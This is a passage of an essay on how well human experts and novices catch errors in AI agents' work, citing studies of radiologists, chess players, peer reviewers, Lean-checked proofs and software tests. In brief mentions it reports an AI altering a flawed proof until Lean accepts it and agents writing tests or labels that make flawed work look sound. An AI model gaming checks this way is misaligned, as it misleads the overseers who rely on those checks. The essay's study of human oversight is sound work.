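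Reviewers can probably learn some of the new places to look for errors. In the Python study, participants recognised far more hidden errors after seeing their first results, though greater suspicion may partly explain this. Tang and colleagues told half of their programmers that Copilot had written the code. Those programmers searched more and repaired the code better, but had a higher mental workload. The others often didn't realise that an AI had written it.

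What reviewers learn may not stay useful. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition include a stable pattern, but Nogueira and colleagues found that error types vary strongly between models and programming languages. Some error patterns seem to be shared across models. All three models in Improta and colleagues' study left inputs unused more often than usual. A much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, still had defects in about two thirds of 600 tasks, although the researchers picked those tasks because they tended to produce problems.

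### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give experts and novices the same mix of human and AI work and measure how well each group tells faulty work from sound work. If experts rely on patterns in human error, their lead over novices should shrink on AI errors, much as chess masters lose most of their memory advantage on random positions. Their lead should stay about the same if they rely mainly on knowing the subject.

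No study seems to have compared how well experts and novices catch both human and AI errors. The study by Tang and colleagues comes closest, but all of its errors came from Copilot, and it didn't set out to compare the two groups. It also shows why researchers would have to control what reviewers believe about who produced the work. For each piece of work, half of the reviewers should see the correct label and half the wrong one, to separate the effect of the errors themselves from the effect of believing that an AI made them.

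Choosing the errors would be the hardest part. If the AI errors were subtler than the human ones, everyone would do worse on them, whether or not their cues still worked. But if the researchers paired each AI error with a human error of the same type in the same place, they would remove the difference they wanted to study. They could use two sets of work, one with errors as they naturally occur when people and agents do the same tasks, and one with pairs matched for type and severity. If experts lost their advantage only in the first set, the likely reason would be that agents make different mistakes or make them in different places. If they lost it in both sets, the cause would more likely be the work around the error, such as the absence of untidiness.

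## Errors that experts miss because of what they expect

An experienced reviewer who knows the subject and how agents tend to go wrong can still miss an error because of what she expects. Some of her expectations concern the content. An accountant who has read hundreds of monthly reports may see what such a report usually contains and overlook a line that doesn't belong. Others concern the source. She may leave a total unchecked because she assumes the software added it correctly. Hiding who did the work would remove her expectations about the source but not about the content.

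Novices miss many of the same errors, so a high miss rate among experts doesn't prove that their expertise did any harm. In some experiments experts did worse than novices. More often they did somewhat better, but by less than their skill would suggest.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

Drew, Võ and Wolfe, in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in five lung scans. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, which means failing to notice something fully visible while paying attention to something else.

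All 25 untrained people who did the same task missed the gorilla, so the radiologists did no worse than novices. They may have done a little better, but Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, point out that too few people noticed it to tell. The gorilla was probably harder to notice because it was dark and the nodules were bright. In laboratory experiments, people tracking white shapes notice an unexpected light grey shape more often than a dark grey one.

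Radiologists also miss real disease when they are looking for something else. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three failed to report the mass and 15 failed to report the lymph nodes. Years of experience didn't predict which radiologists noticed these abnormalities.

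What reviewers are looking for can strongly affect which errors they find. Neuroradiologists who gave 60 brain scans a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for found at least one in an average of 55.5 patients. Every patient had a lesion, though, so being quick to report one could not have worsened these two radiologists' results. Similarly, a reviewer who is checking the figures in an agent's market report may do that well but not notice that the report covers the wrong country.

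*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 comparisons with 1,153 people in total. On average, 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object, a difference that could easily be chance. Results varied widely between comparisons. At a simulated traffic stop, a third of experienced police officers missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But when anaesthesiologists and medical students watched a simulated operation, about two thirds of the anaesthesiologists missed problems such as the patient's head moving, compared with 39% of the students. Experts had no clear advantage even when the unexpected object was relevant to their field, which is surprising because their schemas should make such an object stand out.

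Fingerprint analysis provides one of the clearest cases of experts doing worse than novices. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. For half of each group, the last pair contained a gorilla that covered nearly a whole print and looked like thickened ridges. Nine of the 20 novices noticed it, but only two of the 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on that pair. The analysts were better at the matching itself, with 93% correct against 69% for novices. When the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

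Robson and Tangen think that training teaches analysts to ignore thick ridges, because ridge thickness varies with how hard a finger presses. The evidence is not strong. The difference between analysts and novices is no longer significant if one counts only people who mentioned the large gorilla while comparing the prints. The novices were also about 20 years younger.

Ignoring the gorilla was harmless because it had no bearing on whether the prints matched. The same habit could make experts miss errors if a detail that is harmless in human work signals a problem in an agent's. For example, an academic editor may learn to ignore a wrong page number in a reference because the source nearly always exists. In an AI's reference list, a wrong page number may mean that the model made up the source.

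### A good answer that hides a better one

Expectations can also stop an expert from looking beyond an answer that seems good enough. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter. The five-move solution used smothered mate, a well-known trick, while the three-move solution was less familiar. All the players saw the smothered mate first, then looked for something shorter.

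Players who didn't find the shorter mate got a second version, in which the researchers had moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. The table gives the share who found the three-move mate:

| Players | Smothered mate possible | Smothered mate impossible |
|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
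| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A (well above average) | not tested | 63% |
| Class B (above average) | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

All the masters could find the three-move mate once the familiar one was gone, so they had the necessary knowledge. The familiar mate had reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, who would almost never beat them in a game. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions didn't expect the effect, and predicted that 74% of masters would find the shorter one.

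The players' impression that they had looked for alternatives was misleading. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an eye-tracking experiment in which Candidate Masters said they were searching for a shorter mate. Their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate, and they spent little time looking at the squares needed for the shorter one.

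This could easily happen when someone reviews an agent's analysis. Suppose the agent reports that sales fell because of a price rise. An analyst who has seen this many times finds the explanation convincing, and when she checks for other causes, she mostly looks at the price data again. She may never open the delivery records, which show that the warehouse ran out of stock. This example extrapolates from chess experiments, in which the players came up with the first idea themselves. A reviewer gets the first idea from the agent, and none of the experiments tested whether that makes the effect stronger or weaker.

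In chess, though, the effect was weaker in stronger players, and all the Grand Masters found the three-move mate. In a second experiment, one position had an easier best move. All the experts found it despite a familiar alternative, but fewer than half of the average players did.

In a third experiment, a familiar rule also led experts to reject a sound plan. Bilalić and colleagues recruited 12 chess players who specialised in the same opening. In the first position, the standard plan worked. In the second, one piece stood on a different square, which the players knew ruined the plan. In the third, that piece was still there, but other changes made the plan work again. Only four players, all Grand Masters, chose it. An experienced reviewer may similarly object to a method that is usually wrong without noticing why it is right in this case.

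Some studies have found that relevant knowledge made people do worse than novices. Bilalić and colleagues cite work by Jennifer Wiley in which people looked for a word that connects several others. Those who knew more about baseball did worse on puzzles where baseball suggested a wrong answer. For instance, a fan given "plate", "broken" and "shot" may get stuck on "home plate" when the answer is "glass". In another study, waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container.

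Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were experts in baseball or serving drinks, but the researchers tested them on something else. The objection is fair, but reviewers who learned to check human work may be in a similar position when they check an agent's work.

### Stopping at the first fault

Finding one error can make a reviewer less likely to find the next, an effect radiologists call satisfaction of search. A radiologist who finds a lesion that explains the patient's symptoms may stop looking and miss a second one in the same image. Hults and colleagues distinguish this from inattentional blindness because the radiologist knows that further lesions are possible. They also report that people who do worse on vigilance tests are more prone to satisfaction of search, which leaves open whether experts are more or less prone to it than novices.

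Radiologists have a related problem with incidental findings, which are possible signs of disease other than the one they are looking for. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists learn what to look for and may have a separate search strategy for these findings, rather than just coming across them by chance.

The risk in delegated work is that a reviewer finds a trivial error and stops looking before she finds a serious one. Obvious errors are the most likely to end the search because they are the easiest to find first. For example, a reviewer who corrects an agent's misspelling of a client's name may feel that she has done her job and then approve a forecast based on last year's prices.

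### When errors become rare

Most of what a radiologist or an airport screener checks is fine. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, a target was usually present at least half the time. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues therefore tested the effect of rarer targets in 2005, using a simulated baggage check. People missed about four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports.

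The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards. Professional training therefore doesn't remove the effect, but this doesn't show that experts are more susceptible than novices.

The criterion explains why it can happen to a reviewer who is as skilled and careful as ever. When errors are rare, a faint suspicion is more likely to come from a correct item, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before objecting. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the criterion at:

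c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the share of items that are wrong, and ln is the natural logarithm. For a very good reviewer with a d′ of 3 who checks 1,000 items, this gives:

| Items that are wrong | Criterion (c) | Errors missed | Share of errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 33 | 7% | 33 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 22 | 22% | 12 |
| 10 | 1.53 | 5 | 51% | 1 |

Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 10% of items to 1%, but the number of errors that get past the reviewer falls only from 22 to five. People who rely on the work are still better off with the better agent. However, each remaining error now has about an even chance of getting through, up from roughly one in five. A reviewer's catch rate with an unreliable agent therefore overstates how well she will do with a reliable one.

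This calculation assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to recognise as the earlier ones. If better agents mainly stop making obvious errors, d′ will also fall and reviewers will miss even more.

It also assumes that a miss does no more harm than a needless objection. If a miss does 99 times as much harm, the best criterion is neutral (c = 0) even when only 1% of items are wrong. The reviewer would then catch about nine of the ten errors and raise 66 false alarms. Only about one in eight of her objections would be right, so she would have to keep objecting despite being told repeatedly that nothing was wrong. Without that discipline, her criterion would probably drift towards the one that minimises her visible mistakes.

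Some evidence supports this explanation. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the effect, and only one helped people find more rare targets. That method added short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. It also led to more false alarms, which would be expected if people had lowered their criterion.

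A shift in criterion probably doesn't fully explain why people miss rare targets. People who keep answering "nothing there" can also get into the habit of giving that answer too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which would be a loss of sensitivity rather than a change in criterion.

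### What reviewers expect of a machine

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectations about a source by showing people identical work and changing only its stated source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* with 1,339 teachers in Greece, who averaged about 20 years' experience. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct.

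The proposed grade was always a 5, which was wrong by three points. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would have a gap of 3.

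| Proposed grade | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less if they thought it came from an AI. After Goulas and colleagues adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger with the AI label. The unadjusted difference was about 14%. A 0.30-point difference is equivalent to ten more teachers in every 100 keeping the harsh grade of 5 instead of giving the fair grade of 8. The effect is modest, and many teachers corrected the grade whatever its label.

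For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 0.63 points smaller to 0.41 points larger under the AI label, so they don't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, though a separate test did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades. Teachers also left larger gaps for lenient grades than for harsh ones, whoever had proposed them, perhaps because they were reluctant to take marks away from a student.

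The list made the fair grade easy to work out, so the experiment is better evidence of teachers' willingness to overrule a grade than of their ability to notice an error. It's unclear why the AI label mattered. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers kept the harsh grade because they thought the AI was competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, and they gave these ratings only after choosing their own grade.

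Teaching experience made no significant difference to the effect. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. The study included no novices, so it shows that experienced teachers can defer to an AI's label but not whether they do so more than beginners would.

Software engineers looked longer at code when it was labelled as AI-written. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 engineers, who averaged seven years' experience, while they reviewed four short Python files. People wrote all the code, and the researchers planted faults in it. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, and each passage carried the label for some engineers but not for others.

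The engineers spent more time looking at passages with the label. The increase was about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a complex passage of 25 lines, but there was little difference for very short passages. Their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Khojah and colleagues treat shorter jumps as a sign of more detailed reading, so they conclude that the engineers took longer but were no more thorough. That may underrate the extra time, because someone can read a line twice without making shorter jumps. The study didn't measure whether anyone found the planted faults.

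Some of the extra time may also have come from reading the label rather than from suspicion. The label included the instruction that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 engineers said they used the instruction in their review. Some went back and forth between the instruction and the code to see whether they matched. This is a sensible check for a claim–evidence mismatch, but the engineers couldn't do it with the unlabelled code.

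Interviews showed that one test manager trusted AI more than people to get the logic right and looked mainly for poor style. A developer expected AI to make logical errors that automated tests would miss, so he concentrated on the logic. If both had reviewed an AI-written function with a logical error, the developer would probably have been more likely to catch it, even though the test manager had three times his experience.

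## Why being able to do a task and being able to check it are different skills

The test manager's years in software did not guarantee that he would catch a logical error, because the skill of doing the work (production skill) is different from the skill of judging whether it is right (verification skill).

Some tasks are easier to check than to do. Anyone can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. For other tasks, only someone who can do the work can check it, which is why hospitals ask surgeons to review other surgeons' operations.

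Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it. Solving a hard one can take an hour, but checking it only means confirming that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the solver hasn't changed any printed clues. A child who couldn't solve the puzzle can do this and be certain whether the answer is correct.

Checking a legal argument takes much of the knowledge needed to write it. Suppose an agent writes a memo saying that a tenant may withhold rent, and supports it with a real case, quoted correctly. The argument still fails if a higher court later overturned that case, or if the tenant had to give written notice first. The memo doesn't list these conditions, so a reviewer has to know about them already.

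An agent can also choose the wrong statistical method. For example, it might analyze 40 patients' blood pressure before and after a treatment using a test meant for two separate groups of people. The arithmetic is right and the output looks normal, so a reviewer can catch the error only if they know that each patient's second reading should be compared with the same patient's first.

The rules of sudoku state everything that makes a solution correct, in a form anyone can apply, but nobody has written such rules for the memo. Many tasks fall in between. For example, a diner can taste the salt in a meal but not that the rice was left warm overnight.

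Rejecting work also takes less knowledge than approving it. A traveller who knows that a museum closes on Mondays can reject an itinerary that includes a Monday visit, even if she couldn't plan a better trip. To approve an itinerary, she would have to know that every part of it works. A novice's objection may therefore be very informative even when the novice knows too little to approve the work reliably.

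### Good programmers who are poor debuggers

Programming teachers have compared the two skills directly, because students must both write programs and find faults in them. In *An Analysis of Patterns of Debugging Among Novice Computer Science Students*, Ahmadzadeh, Elliman and Higgins (2005) found that 66% of the good debuggers in their course were good programmers, but only 39% of the good programmers were good debuggers. The good programmers who debugged badly often had trouble understanding someone else's program.

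Many students who did well at either programming or debugging clearly did less well at the other. These percentages also seem to show that debugging requires programming skill but not the reverse, but some of that asymmetry arises because fewer students counted as good debuggers. If 39 of every 100 good programmers were good debuggers, and those 39 made up 66% of all good debuggers, there were only about 59 good debuggers for every 100 good programmers. Even if every good debugger had been a good programmer, at least 41% of the good programmers would have fallen short at debugging. A lower bar for debugging would have changed the percentages.

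Fitzgerald and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging*, found a similar pattern among 21 students at seven colleges and universities. Most of the good debuggers were good programmers, but some good programmers debugged badly. *An Investigation Into Secondary School Students' Debugging Behaviour in Python* (2025) cites both studies for this general pattern. Fitzgerald's students found 70% of the bugs and could fix nearly all of those they found. As in the Python study with the coding agent, most of the difficulty was in noticing the error.

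Other research shows that reading and writing code have a lot in common. Raymond Lister and colleagues tested beginners in several countries on tracing, or working out by hand what code will do. Many did badly, which suggested that students who can't write programs often can't read them reliably either. *Relationships Between Reading, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming* (Lopez, Whalley and colleagues, 2008) then compared students' scores on exam questions about tracing code, explaining its purpose in plain English and writing it. Tracing and explaining scores together accounted for 46% of the variation in writing scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68. Exam questions measure skills imperfectly, so the true relationship is probably stronger.

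Tracing code and explaining it also help catch different errors. A student who can trace a loop may correctly work out that it ends with the number 9, but not realise that it finds the largest number in a list. If the task was to find the smallest, only a student who can explain what the code is for will notice the problem. For the same reason, a reviewer who confirms each step of an agent's work without seeing what the steps do together will miss method errors.

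These results fit with the debugging studies if being able to read code is necessary but not sufficient for finding bugs. The exam questions used short pieces of working code. Someone looking for a bug has to read longer code, keep track of both what it should do and what it does, and decide where to look. The participants were all beginners, so the gap may be smaller among professionals. Comparing people's scores on doing and checking a task can't show whether someone could learn to check it without learning to do it.

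### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

Even a mathematical proof, which is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to judge it, usually leaves out the reasons why one line follows from another. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock tracked the eyes of research mathematicians and first-year students who were deciding whether short arguments were valid. The students spent proportionately more time on surface features such as formulas, while the mathematicians looked back and forth more between neighbouring lines, apparently to work out the missing reasons.

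However, the mathematicians sometimes disagreed about whether even a short argument was valid. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* by asking 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument from undergraduate calculus. The argument derived the integral of 1/x by taking a limit of the integrals of nearby powers of x, without justifying the use of the limit. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most who had accepted it didn't change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised.

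At least some of the disagreement came from different standards, since some people saw the gap and still accepted the argument. For someone relying on the review, this can have the same effect as missing the gap. If two statisticians disagree about how much justification an analysis needs, whether a weak one gets through depends on who reviews it.

### How many planted errors peer reviewers find

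Scientific journals ask researchers to review each other's papers before publication, so nearly all peer reviewers have done the kind of work they are checking. In two 1998 trials, researchers planted errors in a paper to see how many of them the reviewers would find.

For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the *British Medical Journal* was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two weaknesses. No reviewer found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports didn't help them find more.

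Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a paper about a drug for migraine, with ten major and 13 minor errors. Of the 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal who returned a review, 199 made one of these recommendations:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
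| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

The reviewers found about a third of the major errors, and 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions. The 20 professionals at the technology company also nearly always missed this kind of error, a claim–evidence mismatch.

These catch rates may understate what the reviewers noticed, because someone who has found three good reasons to reject a paper has little reason to list seven more. The reviewers were also better at deciding whether to accept the paper than the catch rates suggest, since only 15 of the 199 would have accepted it as it was. But people who delegate to an agent usually want to correct the work and use it, which is closer to recommending revision, and the reviewers who recommended revision missed 70% of the major errors. Neither catch rate measures how often reviewers criticised something that was sound.

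Expert approval is therefore evidence that work is right, but often weaker evidence than people assume. Suppose one report in five contains a serious error, and an expert catches a third of these errors and never objects to a sound report. After she approves a report, the chance that it has a serious error is:

P(error | approved) = (0.2 × 0.67) / (0.2 × 0.67 + 0.8) ≈ 14%

Her approval has reduced the risk from 20% to 14%. A second expert with the same catch rate would reduce it to 10%, but only if the two tended to miss different errors. Experts with the same training may well miss the same ones. Training in how to review might help, though a later trial found it helped peer reviewers only slightly.

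Experts may also have too little time to review an agent's work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, had groups of agents do research in several areas of optimization theory and physical science. They found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months. They also say they may lack both the time and the ability to decide whether some of the results deserve trust.

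### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

One way around these limits is to have the agent produce something a machine can check. In mathematics, the most popular tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that users need to trust only the kernel, not the proof. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI wrote the proof.

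Writing a proof in code that a computer can check makes it more like a sudoku, because nobody has to follow the argument to know that it works. But someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one, just as someone checking a sudoku has to confirm that the grid still has the original clues.

OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics in October 2026 illustrates the difference between producing work and checking it. The company posted 722 manuscripts about 372 problems on October 6, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct statements.

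About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The three withdrawn papers did not. This is expected, since Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, but a single error isn't enough to compare error rates between the two groups.

Buzzard explains what can go wrong even when Lean accepts a proof. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

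People would notice this mistake, because Lean would reject any attempted proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the Lean version required a, b and c to all be odd. Two odd numbers add up to an even one, so the statement would be true, and a student could prove it in a minute. Lean would rightly accept the proof, and a reader who looked only at the result would think someone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

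To spot the extra word "odd", a reviewer needs to understand the theorem and read Lean, but doesn't need to know anything about the very difficult proof, so checking this theorem takes far less knowledge than proving it. Mathematicians who don't know Lean would still be novices at part of the checking, because they might not know how Lean treats zero.

Some statements are much harder to check. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for some of the most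 complicated groups. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but the proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code in OpenAI's release, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main result whenever a paper came with code would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

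These errors seem to be common in other projects too. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, reports that most problems so far have come from matching the formal statement to the paper. For example, the code may assume something that the paper sets out to prove. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026), which examined ten earlier OpenAI results, similarly concludes that Lean provides a strong check on the derivation, but people still have to establish what the proved statement means.

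### A correct theorem with a different proof

Lean code can also state the right theorem but prove it differently from the paper. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. When an AI translates a flawed argument into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the written version may still contain the flaw.

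How much this matters depends on what the reviewer is checking. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole (*Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, 2026) that mistakes in stating a problem are serious, but differences in the argument are less worrying if the solution stands. He is right for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but someone who wants to learn the method from the paper, or adapt it to another problem, also needs the written argument to be right.

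In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), human graders assessed AI-assisted solutions to a set of mathematical problems. Some of the Lean code contained a shortcut, such as the command "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof, or an added axiom, which Lean takes as given. The accompanying written proof was correct in 11% of cases with such a shortcut and 49% of cases without one. Complete Lean code was therefore a good sign, but about half of the written proofs that came with it were still wrong. A reviewer has to know to look for "sorry" and added axioms, though this is easy to learn and a simple search will find them.

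Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is too hard in general. This worst-case result doesn't mean that a particular theorem is hard to translate or check, and Buzzard says that a human Lean expert can usually tell easily whether a Lean statement matches the original.

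Some mathematicians object to relying on Lean. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority, since he hasn't convinced himself they are true. Lean can also have bugs, and Xena mentions one that affected the soundness of its checks. But Lean is a better authority than most experts in one respect. According to de Moura in *Lean* (2026), people can export a proof and check it with independent software, whereas nobody can rerun an expert's judgement.

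DeMillo and Lipton (2026) object more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to accept a theorem by reading, criticising and building on its proof, and that large numbers of unread machine proofs bypass this process. Their argument is a good reason to want people to understand proofs, but it does little to show that the theorems are false. It also assumes that human readers reliably catch errors, which is hard to reconcile with how often qualified reviewers disagree or miss them.

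### Software tests

Software tests do a similar job for code. A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer, so a reviewer can learn something about the program without reading it. Tests are weaker than proofs because they cover only the chosen inputs.

Suppose an agent writes a function that returns the number of days in February, and treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2025, but fails for 1900, which had 28 days in February because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A reviewer has to know this rule to think of testing 1900, but doesn't need to know how to program. The Python programmers who missed the ignored refunds knew how to program, but didn't think of the case that would have exposed the error.

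De Moura describes an AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression program, into Lean. The new version passed zlib's tests, and the AI then proved that it was correct for every possible input. Even then, "correct" means only that the program satisfies the formal statement. For a compression program, someone might ask for a proof that unpacking a packed file always gives back the original. A program that leaves every file unchanged would satisfy this without compressing anything.

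If the agent also writes the tests or the formal statement, the same misunderstanding can affect both the work and the check. An agent that thinks every fourth year is a leap year may write a test that expects 29 days in February 1900, which had 28, and its code will pass. The reviewer then learns only that the agent was consistent, so it makes sense for a reviewer with little time to read the tests before the code and add a few cases whose answers she knows from her own work.

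Reviewers can make the same mistake with any automatic score. The professionals who built a model to predict which employees would leave got an accuracy score above 90%. The score was calculated correctly, but it measured how well the model matched a label that the agent had invented. Rechecking the calculation would not have exposed this. Someone had to question what the score meant, which takes knowledge of data science or at least of how rarely anyone can predict a resignation.

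## Why delegation helps novices most where they can check least

Novices tend to gain most from delegating the tasks they are least able to check, because the agent supplies the same knowledge that checking its work would take. When an agent builds a model, someone who can't program gets a working prototype instead of nothing, while a data scientist mostly saves time. The person who gains more is often the one who knows too little to question the model's accuracy score.

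### Where weaker workers gain most

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by chat for a software company. They were given an AI assistant that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, they solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained much more, up to 30%, and workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

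Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the weaker workers had begun to write like the stronger ones. This suggests that the assistant passed on what the best workers already did, which would explain why it helped them so little. Even so, the best workers followed its suggestions more and more often.

Customer support doesn't always benefit in this way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI improved how workers dealt with customers but did not make them more likely to solve the problem. The AI also disrupted the work of top performers.

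In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals two short writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email, and let half of them use ChatGPT for the second. The ChatGPT group took 40% less time than the other half, and their work was rated 18% higher. Within that group, people with low grades on the first task improved most, while people with high grades kept their grades and saved time.

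Without ChatGPT, people who wrote well the first time tended to write well again, with a correlation of 0.41 between the two grades. With ChatGPT, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because most people handed in ChatGPT's writing. A third of the ChatGPT group said they submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited typically spent a few minutes, and longer editing didn't lead to better grades.

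The higher grades therefore aren't evidence that weak writers could tell good text from bad. Noy and Zhang also chose tasks that didn't require precise facts, so an invented figure may not have lowered a writer's grade.

### Where AI makes people worse

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4, the best model available in mid-2023, helped consultants at Boston Consulting Group with one task and harmed their work on another. About half of the 758 consultants in the study developed a new shoe, from the first idea to the press release. AI raised the quality of their work by about 30%, and those who had done worse on a trial task without AI gained the most.

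The other consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands could grow the most. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone just gave it the instructions and files. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews with company staff changed the answer.

| Consultants | Chose the right brand | Coherence of their argument (1–10) | Average time |
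|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 and a lesson on using it | 60% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

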